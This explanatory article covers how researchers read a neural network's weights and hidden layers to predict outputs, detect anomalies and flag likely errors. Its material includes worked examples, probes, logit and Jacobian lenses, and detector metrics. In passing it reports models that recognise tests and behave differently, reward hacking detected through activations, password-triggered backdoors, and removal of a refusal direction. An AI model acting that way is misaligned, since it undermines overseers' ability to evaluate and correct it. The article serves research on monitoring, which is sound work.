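# Using a neural network's hidden layers to predict its outputs and detect anomalies in deployment

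## What do weights, biases and hidden layers do, and why inspect them?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple calculations. The units that perform these calculations are arranged in layers. The input layer receives the data, and the output layer delivers the result. Any layers between them are called hidden because users do not normally see them, but whoever runs the program can record every number they produce. Researchers hope to use these recordings to predict what a network will do and to detect problems while it is in use.

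A neural network's calculations depend on two kinds of learned numbers, weights and biases. A weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted input, which shifts the point at which the unit responds. Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights and biases and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, but the activations change with each input. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a hidden layer produces for a given input.

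### A network small enough to calculate by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, a hidden layer of two units, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

y = 2·h1 + h2 − 0.5

Unit h1 has weights 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. Unit h2 has weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0. The output has weights 2 and 1 and a bias of −0.5. The function max(0, …) replaces any negative number with zero, so a unit stays at zero until its weighted input passes a threshold. Without a nonlinear function like this, the hidden layer would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

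For the input (1, 1), h1 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and h2 is 1 − 1 = 0, so the output is 2 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. For the input (1, −1), the sum inside h1 is −1, which becomes 0, and h2 is 1 − (−1) = 2, so the output is 0 + 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 again. Someone who saw only the outputs could not tell these inputs apart, even though they activate different hidden units, with activations of (1, 0) for the first input and (0, 2) for the second.

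Changing a single learned number, the bias of h1, from −1 to 0 raises the value of h1 for (1, 1) from 1 to 2, and the output from 1.5 to 3.5. The output for (1, −1) doesn't change, because the sum inside h1 is now 0 and h1 still contributes nothing.

| Input | Hidden values | Output | Output with the bias of h1 at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 2) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
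| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (−3, 2) | (0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The original and altered networks give the same output for every input whose two numbers add up to zero or less. A test that used only such inputs, even thousands of them, would miss the difference, but comparing the biases would reveal it. We can also use the weights and biases to prove something about every possible input, which no amount of testing could do. Neither hidden unit can fall below zero and both output weights are positive, so y can never be lower than −0.5.

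The last two rows of the table show a limit of inspecting a hidden layer. The inputs (0, 0) and (−3, 2) are quite different, but both produce hidden values of (0, 0). A layer can discard information about its input, and inspecting that layer cannot recover it.

### From nine learned numbers to billions

A language model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude works on the same principle. It first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number. The model then looks up a learned list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a long series of layers. The final step gives each token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks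 a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then works on each token separately. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the list for "bat" may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features once attention has brought in the word "baseball" from earlier in the sentence. In its classic form, the feed-forward part is a larger version of the hand-worked network. It multiplies by a table of weights, adds biases, replaces negative values with zero, multiplies by a second table, and adds a second set of biases. Newer models often use a more elaborate function than max(0, …), but the outline is the same.

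Neither part overwrites what it receives. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field, the output of each part is added to a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output

At any depth, the residual stream is the token's original list plus everything the layers so far have added. This makes it convenient to read, and many monitoring methods start by reading it at a chosen layer.

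The weights of an ordinary deployed model stay fixed during a conversation, while each token produces a new set of activations. A model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers produces about 131 million residual-stream values for a 1,000-token text, not counting the values inside the attention and feed-forward parts. Retraining the model changes its weights and therefore its activations for familiar inputs, so a detector that worked on the old version needs testing again on the new one.

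Nobody can read billions of weights individually, as one can read the nine in the hand-worked network, and the units of a large model are also harder to interpret. There, h2 measures how much x1 exceeds x2, but Barez and colleagues report that a single unit in a language model often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Researchers therefore tend to study patterns across many units. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Some of those features have a recognisable meaning, though the survey warns that a plausible label does not prove that the model uses the feature in its computation.

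### The claim, and its separate parts

Teaching texts present the case for looking inside with some confidence. CeSIA's *What is Interpretability?*, a chapter in the textbook of a French AI safety centre, lists among the aims of studying neurons, weights and layers the detection of undesirable behaviour and the flagging of outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. Its stock example is a model that classified chest X-rays well in testing, but did so by picking up marks and traces of the scanning equipment instead of the condition of the lungs. TDWI's *What Is Mechanistic Interpretability in AI* (2026), written for people who work with data, makes the practical promise: someone who knows which internal mechanism performs a kind of reasoning can test that mechanism directly, and need not learn its limits from failures in deployment. ("Mechanistic interpretability" is the usual name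 for research that tries to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.)

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), two quantitative analysts at Barclays, proposed such methods for language models in finance, but acknowledged that the industry had not widely adopted them. In October 2026 they discussed their method for monitoring AI in a Risk.net podcast, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026).

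The claim runs together several things that can succeed or fail independently.

Predicting an output means stating what the model will produce for an input it hasn't processed yet. For the input (3, 0), the formulas above give 6.5. But anyone with the weights can get an output by running the model, so for large models a prediction is useful only if it arrives earlier, takes less compute or covers a whole class of inputs at once, as the floor of −0.5 does.

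Predicting an error also requires a standard of correctness from outside the network. You can't tell from the numbers (1, 0) alone whether 1.5 is the right answer. Researchers can collect many answers that people have marked right or wrong and look for a difference in activations between the two groups. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes how a system could use this difference, returning an answer when the activations indicate it is probably right and otherwise passing the question to another method.

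Detecting an abnormal case requires only a record of what is usual, not a standard of correctness. Suppose the two inputs of the small network are always equal in normal use, so h2 is always 0. If the input (1, −1) arrives, the output of 1.5 looks normal, but h2 is 2. This is a warning, not proof of an error, since an unusual input may be harmless, such as a customer's first question in Welsh. A model can also get an ordinary question wrong while its hidden values look normal.

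CeSIA also mentions the hope that understanding current models will help forecast larger ones that nobody has built yet. This depends on an uncertain assumption about how networks change with size, and evidence about monitoring a deployed model does little to support it.

Output tests alone can be misleading. Barez and colleagues point out that benchmark questions leak into training data and inflate scores, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. They also argue that two models can behave identically but compute their outputs very differently, and that one may rely on a shortcut that fails on new data, just as the two small networks give different outputs once the inputs add up to more than zero. But detailed analysis of a model's internals takes computing power and a lot of researchers' time, and it usually explains only part of the model's behaviour. The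 survey therefore treats output tests as indispensable for quick, broad screening.

Researchers have been slow to test whether inspecting a model's internals is useful. Many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, an assumption Barez and colleagues call "largely untested". *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) argues more narrowly that interpretability researchers rarely test their account of a model by predicting its outputs on new inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that inspection could expose faulty reasoning behind correct answers and anticipate failures, but only if the methods find the same mechanism each time someone applies them.

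### Who can look inside

Investigators can record activations only if they have the model itself or the cooperation of whoever has it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by what they can obtain. Those with white-box access have the weights and the training data, and are typically companies examining their own models. Those with grey-box access have the logs, prompts and records of actions from a deployed system but not the model's internals. Businesses that build on another company's model are usually in this position. Those with black-box access have inputs, outputs and whatever else an outsider can observe. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), however, counts limited access to activations as grey-box, so an evaluator with "grey-box" access may or may not have been able to use the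 methods described here.

An ordinary customer of a hosted model sends text and receives text, sometimes with the probability of each output, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes. Even if a company logs every conversation its staff have with the model, those logs won't include the model's activations.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone with suitable hardware can run it locally and record any value it computes. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek among the models whose developers have released at least some of the details. Most outside assessors have so far worked with black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Some developers now agree to give a few of them closer access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR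 and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems under a protocol that includes a secure on-site environment.

### Probes, anomaly detectors and text monitors

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one, an engineer might run 1,000 requests for help with malware and 1,000 innocent programming questions through the model and record the activation at one layer for each. A simple fitting procedure then finds a bias and a weight for each number in the activation that make the weighted sum high for the first group and low for the second. The probe computes the same sum for each new request, which takes very little computation compared with running the model. In the hand-worked network, a probe for "x1 is greater than x2" only has to check whether h2 is above zero. A good score shows that the information is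 present in the activation, but not that the model uses it, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise. Barez and colleagues recommend checking for this by training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it reaches 90% accuracy on the true labels and 60% on the random ones, only the 30-point difference is evidence of a real pattern. *Loop as a Bridge* (2026) notes that probes can be considerably more accurate than output monitoring on the kind of data they were trained on, but that this lead often vanishes after even a slight distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was built on and the data it meets in use.

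An anomaly detector does not need examples of failures. Its builder records activations from ordinary use, summarises them, and scores each new activation by how much it differs from them. The detector might catch a failure that nobody foresaw, which a probe for malware requests is not designed to do. It will also flag harmless inputs that happen to be unusual. AIhub's *Unsolved ML Safety Problems* (2021) gives the example of an image classifier that received a picture belonging to none of its categories and confidently assigned it to one. A detector could have warned the operator or sent the picture to a human, but according to the article, detectors at the time were not highly reliable. CeSIA describes a more ambitious variant, mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for signs that the network reached its answer in an unusual way, even when the input and the answer both seem ordinary.

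A text monitor is a separate language model that judges a conversation by reading its inputs and outputs. It does not need access to activations, so a customer of a hosted service can use one, and it can follow written instructions about what to look for. However, running a second model adds expense and delay, and it cannot detect anything that does not appear in the text. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), a study of models that exploit flaws in how their work is scored, found that activations often revealed this behaviour while the visible text still looked benign or ambiguous. The study contrasts this with language-model judges that assess a finished response, although an operator can also run a text monitor on a half-written answer at extra cost. The study recommends using both, with activations for early warning and the text for checking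 afterwards.

### How to measure a detector

All of these methods can produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The resulting detector has a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags, and a false negative rate, which is the share of real cases it misses.

Suppose a detector gives four real cases the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless cases the scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

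| Threshold | Real cases missed | False negative rate | Harmless cases flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random real case above a random harmless one. In this example, the four real cases and five harmless ones form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The real cases at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all five harmless ones, the case at 0.6 scores above four, and the case at 0.3 scores above three. The real case scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give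 1. The *Summary of ML Safety Course* explains that the curve plots the share of real cases caught against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It also lists a stricter measure, the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of real cases.

A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable, because AUROC includes performance at thresholds no service would choose and doesn't account for how rare real cases are. For example, if a service has a million conversations a day and 100 of them are real misuse, a detector with a 10% false negative rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of the 100 but also flags 9,999 harmless conversations. A reviewer would open about 112 flagged conversations for each real case found. With a false positive rate of 0.01% and the same false negative rate, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, roughly one for each real case.

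## Can a model's output be predicted from its weights and hidden layers?

Running a network already gives its output, so a prediction is useful only when there are too many possible inputs to run, when the output is so rare that a million runs might never produce it, or when someone wants to know the result before the computation finishes. Researchers have made progress on all three cases, though the most complete results come from networks far smaller than commercial ones.

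### Recovering an algorithm from the weights

The best-known example is a network that does clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer model with 512 units in its feed-forward part to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the network only memorised these pairs and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

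Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights and activations what the network had learned. On a twelve-hour clock, we can add 9 and 5 by turning the hand 9 hours and then 5 more, which leaves it at 2. The network does much the same. It represents each number as an angle and combines two angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

Here w is 2πk/113, where k is the whole number of times the hand goes round as the count runs from 0 to 113. For every candidate answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, an answer that is too high by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. The network instead adds up the results for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer one too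 high would score about −2.

With this formula, a person can work out the network's answer for a pair without running the network. Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that a sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Replacing the real scores with that sum lowered the error on unseen pairs. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

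The network's error when restricted to the five key frequencies fell steadily before its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, which gave early warning of the jump. But the researchers had identified those frequencies in the finished network, so this measure is more useful for explaining a jump afterwards than for forecasting one in a network nobody has analysed yet.

Modular addition is easy to study because the right answers are known and a computer can run all 12,769 pairs in moments. Even so, the account of one network does not necessarily apply to others that do the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes follow-up studies in which changing the training settings produced different circuits, and simple feed-forward networks used many more frequencies than one-layer transformers, the type of network that Nanda and colleagues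 studied. The paper looks for a more abstract algorithm that the different circuits share.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

The output of the nine-number network in the previous section is guaranteed never to fall below −0.5. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a similar lower bound on accuracy. They trained 151 small attention-only models, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

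The attention part gives larger numbers more attention and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number's value multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a 23 receives roughly 41 times as much as a 20.

The model has about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running it on all of them is feasible, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the mechanism to write proofs that require checking far fewer cases.

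| Method of proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Treat the model's separate paths one at a time | 95.31% | about 34 million |
| Also use the account of how each path works | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof has to use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose two unexplained parts can each shift a score by up to 1, but in practice their shifts nearly always cancel out. Unless someone can show why they cancel, the proof has to allow for a shift of 2. These allowances build up from one component to the next, and some of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues regard this compounding as a key obstacle.

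The method probably could not cover a large language model without a far more complete explanation of the model than anyone has. It also needs a formal definition of a correct answer, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "good legal advice". A more modest use is to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program that takes a model's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum performance. A better explanation raises that minimum and shortens the proof.

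### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million replies. A company that tests it with 100,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of never seeing the harmful behavior. If the model then writes 100 million replies a day, the behavior will occur about 100 times a day. *PosteriorBench* (2026) adds that deployed models receive more varied inputs than they did in testing.

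Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested how well one can estimate the probability that a random input makes a particular rare token the model's top choice, without waiting for that to happen. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or lists of English words. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, then selected tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

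One family of methods, importance sampling, looks for inputs that trigger the output. It draws inputs from an altered distribution q, in which likely triggers are more common than in the real distribution p, and corrects for this by giving each trigger it finds a weight of p(x)/q(x). For example, if 1 in 100,000 real inputs triggers the output and q makes every trigger 1,000 times as common, 10,000 draws from q produce about 100 triggers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by the 10,000 draws gives an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, which matches the real frequency.

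The other family, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a trigger. In its main version, Wu and Hilton recorded the activation just before the output step for 65,536 ordinary inputs. They split each activation into a part that pushes towards the target token and a remainder, then paired every first part with every remainder to make more than four billion synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. This method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

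Both families beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling usually did best. Wu and Hilton still wanted to pursue extrapolation because importance sampling fails when its search finds no trigger, as it would for a backdoor that only a long password activates.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in this comparison. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula could not handle. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in deployment. Parulekar and Liu proposed a score that can handle zeros and a new estimator that approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of the activations that reach each stage pass it, the estimate after six stages is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

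When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias. The staged method samples from a fitted approximation of the model's activations, so it inherits any error in the fit.

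Wu and Hilton varied the input and always took the model's top choice. But commercial models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same request can get a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next. Two papers from 2026 study rare outputs from a fixed input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates the chance of a harmful answer to a given request by creating an unsafe version of the model, sampling from it, and reweighting the results. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* addresses rare sequences of output, with AI agents as the intended application.

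*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden layers more directly. Its method samples only from the original model, but pauses at intervals to focus on partial answers whose activations suggest that the rare event is getting closer. In safety-related tests on small and large modern models, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling. The activations do not have to be very accurate, because they only guide the search and the method reweights its results to compensate, so a poor signal mostly wastes samples.

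### Reading a prediction from an earlier layer

A probability says how often something will happen, not whether it is about to happen in the conversation at hand. For that, researchers turn to activations. The simplest technique, the logit lens, borrows the last step of the model itself. That step rescales the final residual stream (normalisation) and multiplies it by a table of weights called the output matrix, W_U. The result is a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The logit lens does exactly the same to the residual stream h after an earlier layer ℓ:

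logit lens at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

This needs no training because the model already contains both the normalisation and the matrix. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at an intermediate layer may already indicate the final token.

Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a demonstration page for a related technique, uses the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" A tiny model that answers it could have a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its output weights are (5, 0) for "spider", (0, 5) for "eight" and (0, 2) for "six", and normalisation scales the stream to a length of 1. Halfway through, the stream is (4, 3), which normalises to (0.8, 0.6) and gives scores of 4 for "spider", 3 for "eight" and 1.2 for "six". The remaining layers add (−1, 1), so the final stream is (3, 4).

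| Where the stream is read | Stream | "spider" | "eight" | "six" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | (4, 3) | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| Final layer | (3, 4) | 25% | 69% | 6% |

The reading at the halfway point, "spider", is wrong as a forecast of the model's output, "eight". It shows what the model would output if the remaining layers did nothing, but here those layers change the result. The reading might still be informative, since "spider" is a sensible step toward "eight".

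It might also be an illusion. If the model's later layers routinely swap the two numbers, then (4, 3) was always going to become (3, 4), and the model never represented "spider". The logit lens gives the same 70% in both cases. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic's interpretability researchers in Transformer Circuits Thread, aims to fix this weakness. The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, and it tends to produce gibberish in early layers, where this is least true.

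The proposed replacement, the Jacobian lens, first translates the stream into the coordinates of the final layer:

Jacobian lens at layer ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

The matrix J_ℓ describes how, on average over a thousand prompts, a small change in the stream at layer ℓ changes the final stream at the same token and later ones. In the model that swaps its numbers, J_ℓ would make the same swap, so the lens would correctly give "eight". If J_ℓ leaves the stream unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

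The new lens also has limits. Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the model, and except in some extensions, it can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token. It treats the rest of the network as a fixed linear step, though the real layers respond differently to different inputs. Its readings also don't really forecast the next word. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The readings switched to the upcoming token only in the last few layers.

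### When a model settles on a multiple-choice answer

Multiple-choice questions make the timing easier to study, because the output is one letter in a known place. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tested two fairly small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on 2,365 school science questions with four options each. They also used 100 trivial questions that state the colour of an object and then ask for it.

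Probes were trained on the residual stream at several points, including the line break after the last option and the "Answer: (" just before the letter. At the line break, a probe on the middle layers could already identify the winning option with high accuracy. At "Answer: (", probes did poorly until the late layers and then improved sharply.

These results don't show whether the early probe detects an option's position or its letter, since the first option is normally labelled A. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters while leaving the texts in place, so that the first option might be labelled C. They did not retrain the probes. The line-break probe's accuracy at predicting the new letter collapsed in every layer, but it still predicted the position of the winning text well in the middle layers. Close to the answer, however, the late layers encoded the letter but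 no longer the position.

Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select the content of an answer and later find its letter. The researchers also edited the activations along the direction that a probe had learned, to test whether the models use this information, and report that the results supported this two-stage account.

Someone who builds such a predictor could easily be wrong about what it detects. A "letter probe" at the line break would score well on ordinary questions but fail the first test with unusual labels, because it was never detecting the letter.

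The prediction also arrives only a few tokens before the answer, on easy questions in a fixed format. A probe trained on the science questions also ranked the options perfectly on the colour questions, but the prompts for those questions already contain the correct word. When a model writes pages of reasoning before it answers, there may be no settled answer for a probe to find at the start. Predicting which option a model will choose is also different from knowing whether that option is correct, which the next section discusses.

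### Do single neurons have readable meanings?

Lenses and probes read the combined result of many units. Predicting a language model's behaviour from its parts, as Nanda and colleagues did for their small network, requires parts whose functions can be identified. The obvious candidates are neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward layers, but for years most researchers thought these were the wrong parts to study. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron had turned out not to be a natural unit for human understanding. One famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

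The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts overlap. Two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept gets its own direction: (1, 0) for cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for cars and (−0.5, −0.87) for poems. As long as only one concept is present at a time, the two values together identify it. But the first neuron's value changes for all three, so someone studying that neuron alone couldn't match it to a single concept. If networks work like this, individual neurons are no use as units of explanation, and researchers first need something like a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts.

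Evidence against this view built up during 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of those examples, retrained the old image model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

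For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many neurons that seem to mix several jobs turn out to have one job that extended naturally to new cases. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

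In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, recovering 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off.

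*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published through Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and a question about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper in the first and the author of the fourth Gospel in the second. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

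Facts were still spread across neurons, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. But those neurons mostly stood for related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used interpretable neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

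Tigges and colleagues had found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations while the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), one of the replies that came within weeks, applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token. A person tracing a prediction has to follow all of those neurons, so the lower percentage is little help.

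testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the Goodfire work but recalled why people wanted interpretability in the first place: to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that fits the text researchers happened to examine has not yet passed that test.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting overlapping concepts in the residual stream, where the pressure to compress is greatest, but not among the neurons. Overlap in the stream would still be a serious obstacle to reading weights, because it can make two neurons appear strongly connected when they never affect each other in practice. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study such connections, which they call interference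 weights. They argue that these weights would remain even with a perfect list of concepts, and would suggest functions that the model doesn't have.

Recent studies give strong evidence against the claim that neurons are mostly meaningless. But they mainly show that people can describe a model's parts and predict when a given part will activate. It is much harder to predict from those descriptions what a large model will write in reply to an unfamiliar request.

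### Why Google DeepMind gave up on complete reverse-engineering

Before this dispute began, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published at the end of 2025, attributes the change to disappointing progress, both the team's own and other people's. It lists superposition as one of the obstacles. Sparse autoencoders also left errors in their reconstruction of activations that showed no sign of going away. Models compensate when a researcher disables a part, which makes it harder to determine by experiment what that part does. And the behaviour that matters most now often involves long reasoning, random sampling and many rounds of tool use, while a circuit diagram describes only a single step.

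The team's experience with sparse autoencoders strongly influenced its pivot. It had spent much of 2024 improving how faithfully they reconstructed activations, without learning whether they were useful. When it tried them on practical tasks, classifiers built from readable features generally did not hold up better on unfamiliar data, contrary to one of its main predictions. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says that the autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but performed worse than simple probes and similar tools when researchers already knew what they were looking for. Nanda leads the team and also led the work on modular addition.

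The team wants researchers to judge work on complete reverse-engineering by whether it helps with a concrete task, and to try the simplest methods first. It does not claim that complete reverse-engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction, which Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

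This programme still uses prediction to test explanations. A researcher who thinks they know why a model behaves in a certain way should be able to name a small change to the prompt that would stop the behaviour, and then test that change. Claims about activations can be tested in the same way. If a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply.

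## Can hidden layers show in advance that an answer or action will go wrong?

A wrong answer from a language model usually reads as smoothly as a right one. An operator who knew beforehand which answers were likely to be wrong could send those questions to a stronger model or to a person. Researchers have trained probes to give this warning after a model has read the question, while it writes, and before an agent takes its next action.

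### How to build a correctness probe

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, built probes that estimate whether a model will solve a problem before it has written a word. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give the model a question with a known answer and record the residual stream at the end of the prompt. In chat models, the last few tokens are fixed markers that signal the start of the reply.
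2. Let the model answer, and label the question 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lugoloobi and colleagues usually sampled five answers and checked the most common one.
3. Repeat this for many questions and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activation.
4. Use questions held back from the fitting to choose the best layer and token position.
5. Test the chosen probe once, on new questions.

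With w for the learned weights and h for the activation, the logistic regression turns the probe's weighted sum, w·h, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the learned weights are (0.8, −0.5). A question with the activation (2, 1) gives a sum of 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, which corresponds to a 75% chance of success. A question with the activation (0.5, 2) gives a sum of −0.6, which corresponds to a 35% chance.

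To find the weights, the fitting procedure minimises

−Σ [c·log p + (1 − c)·log(1 − p)] + α·‖w‖²

where c is the label. The sum grows when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term penalises large weights, because an activation contains thousands of numbers and a probe could otherwise memorise the training questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues also rescaled the probabilities on held-back questions, so that a prediction of 75% should come true about three times in four.

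### Predicting success in maths and programming

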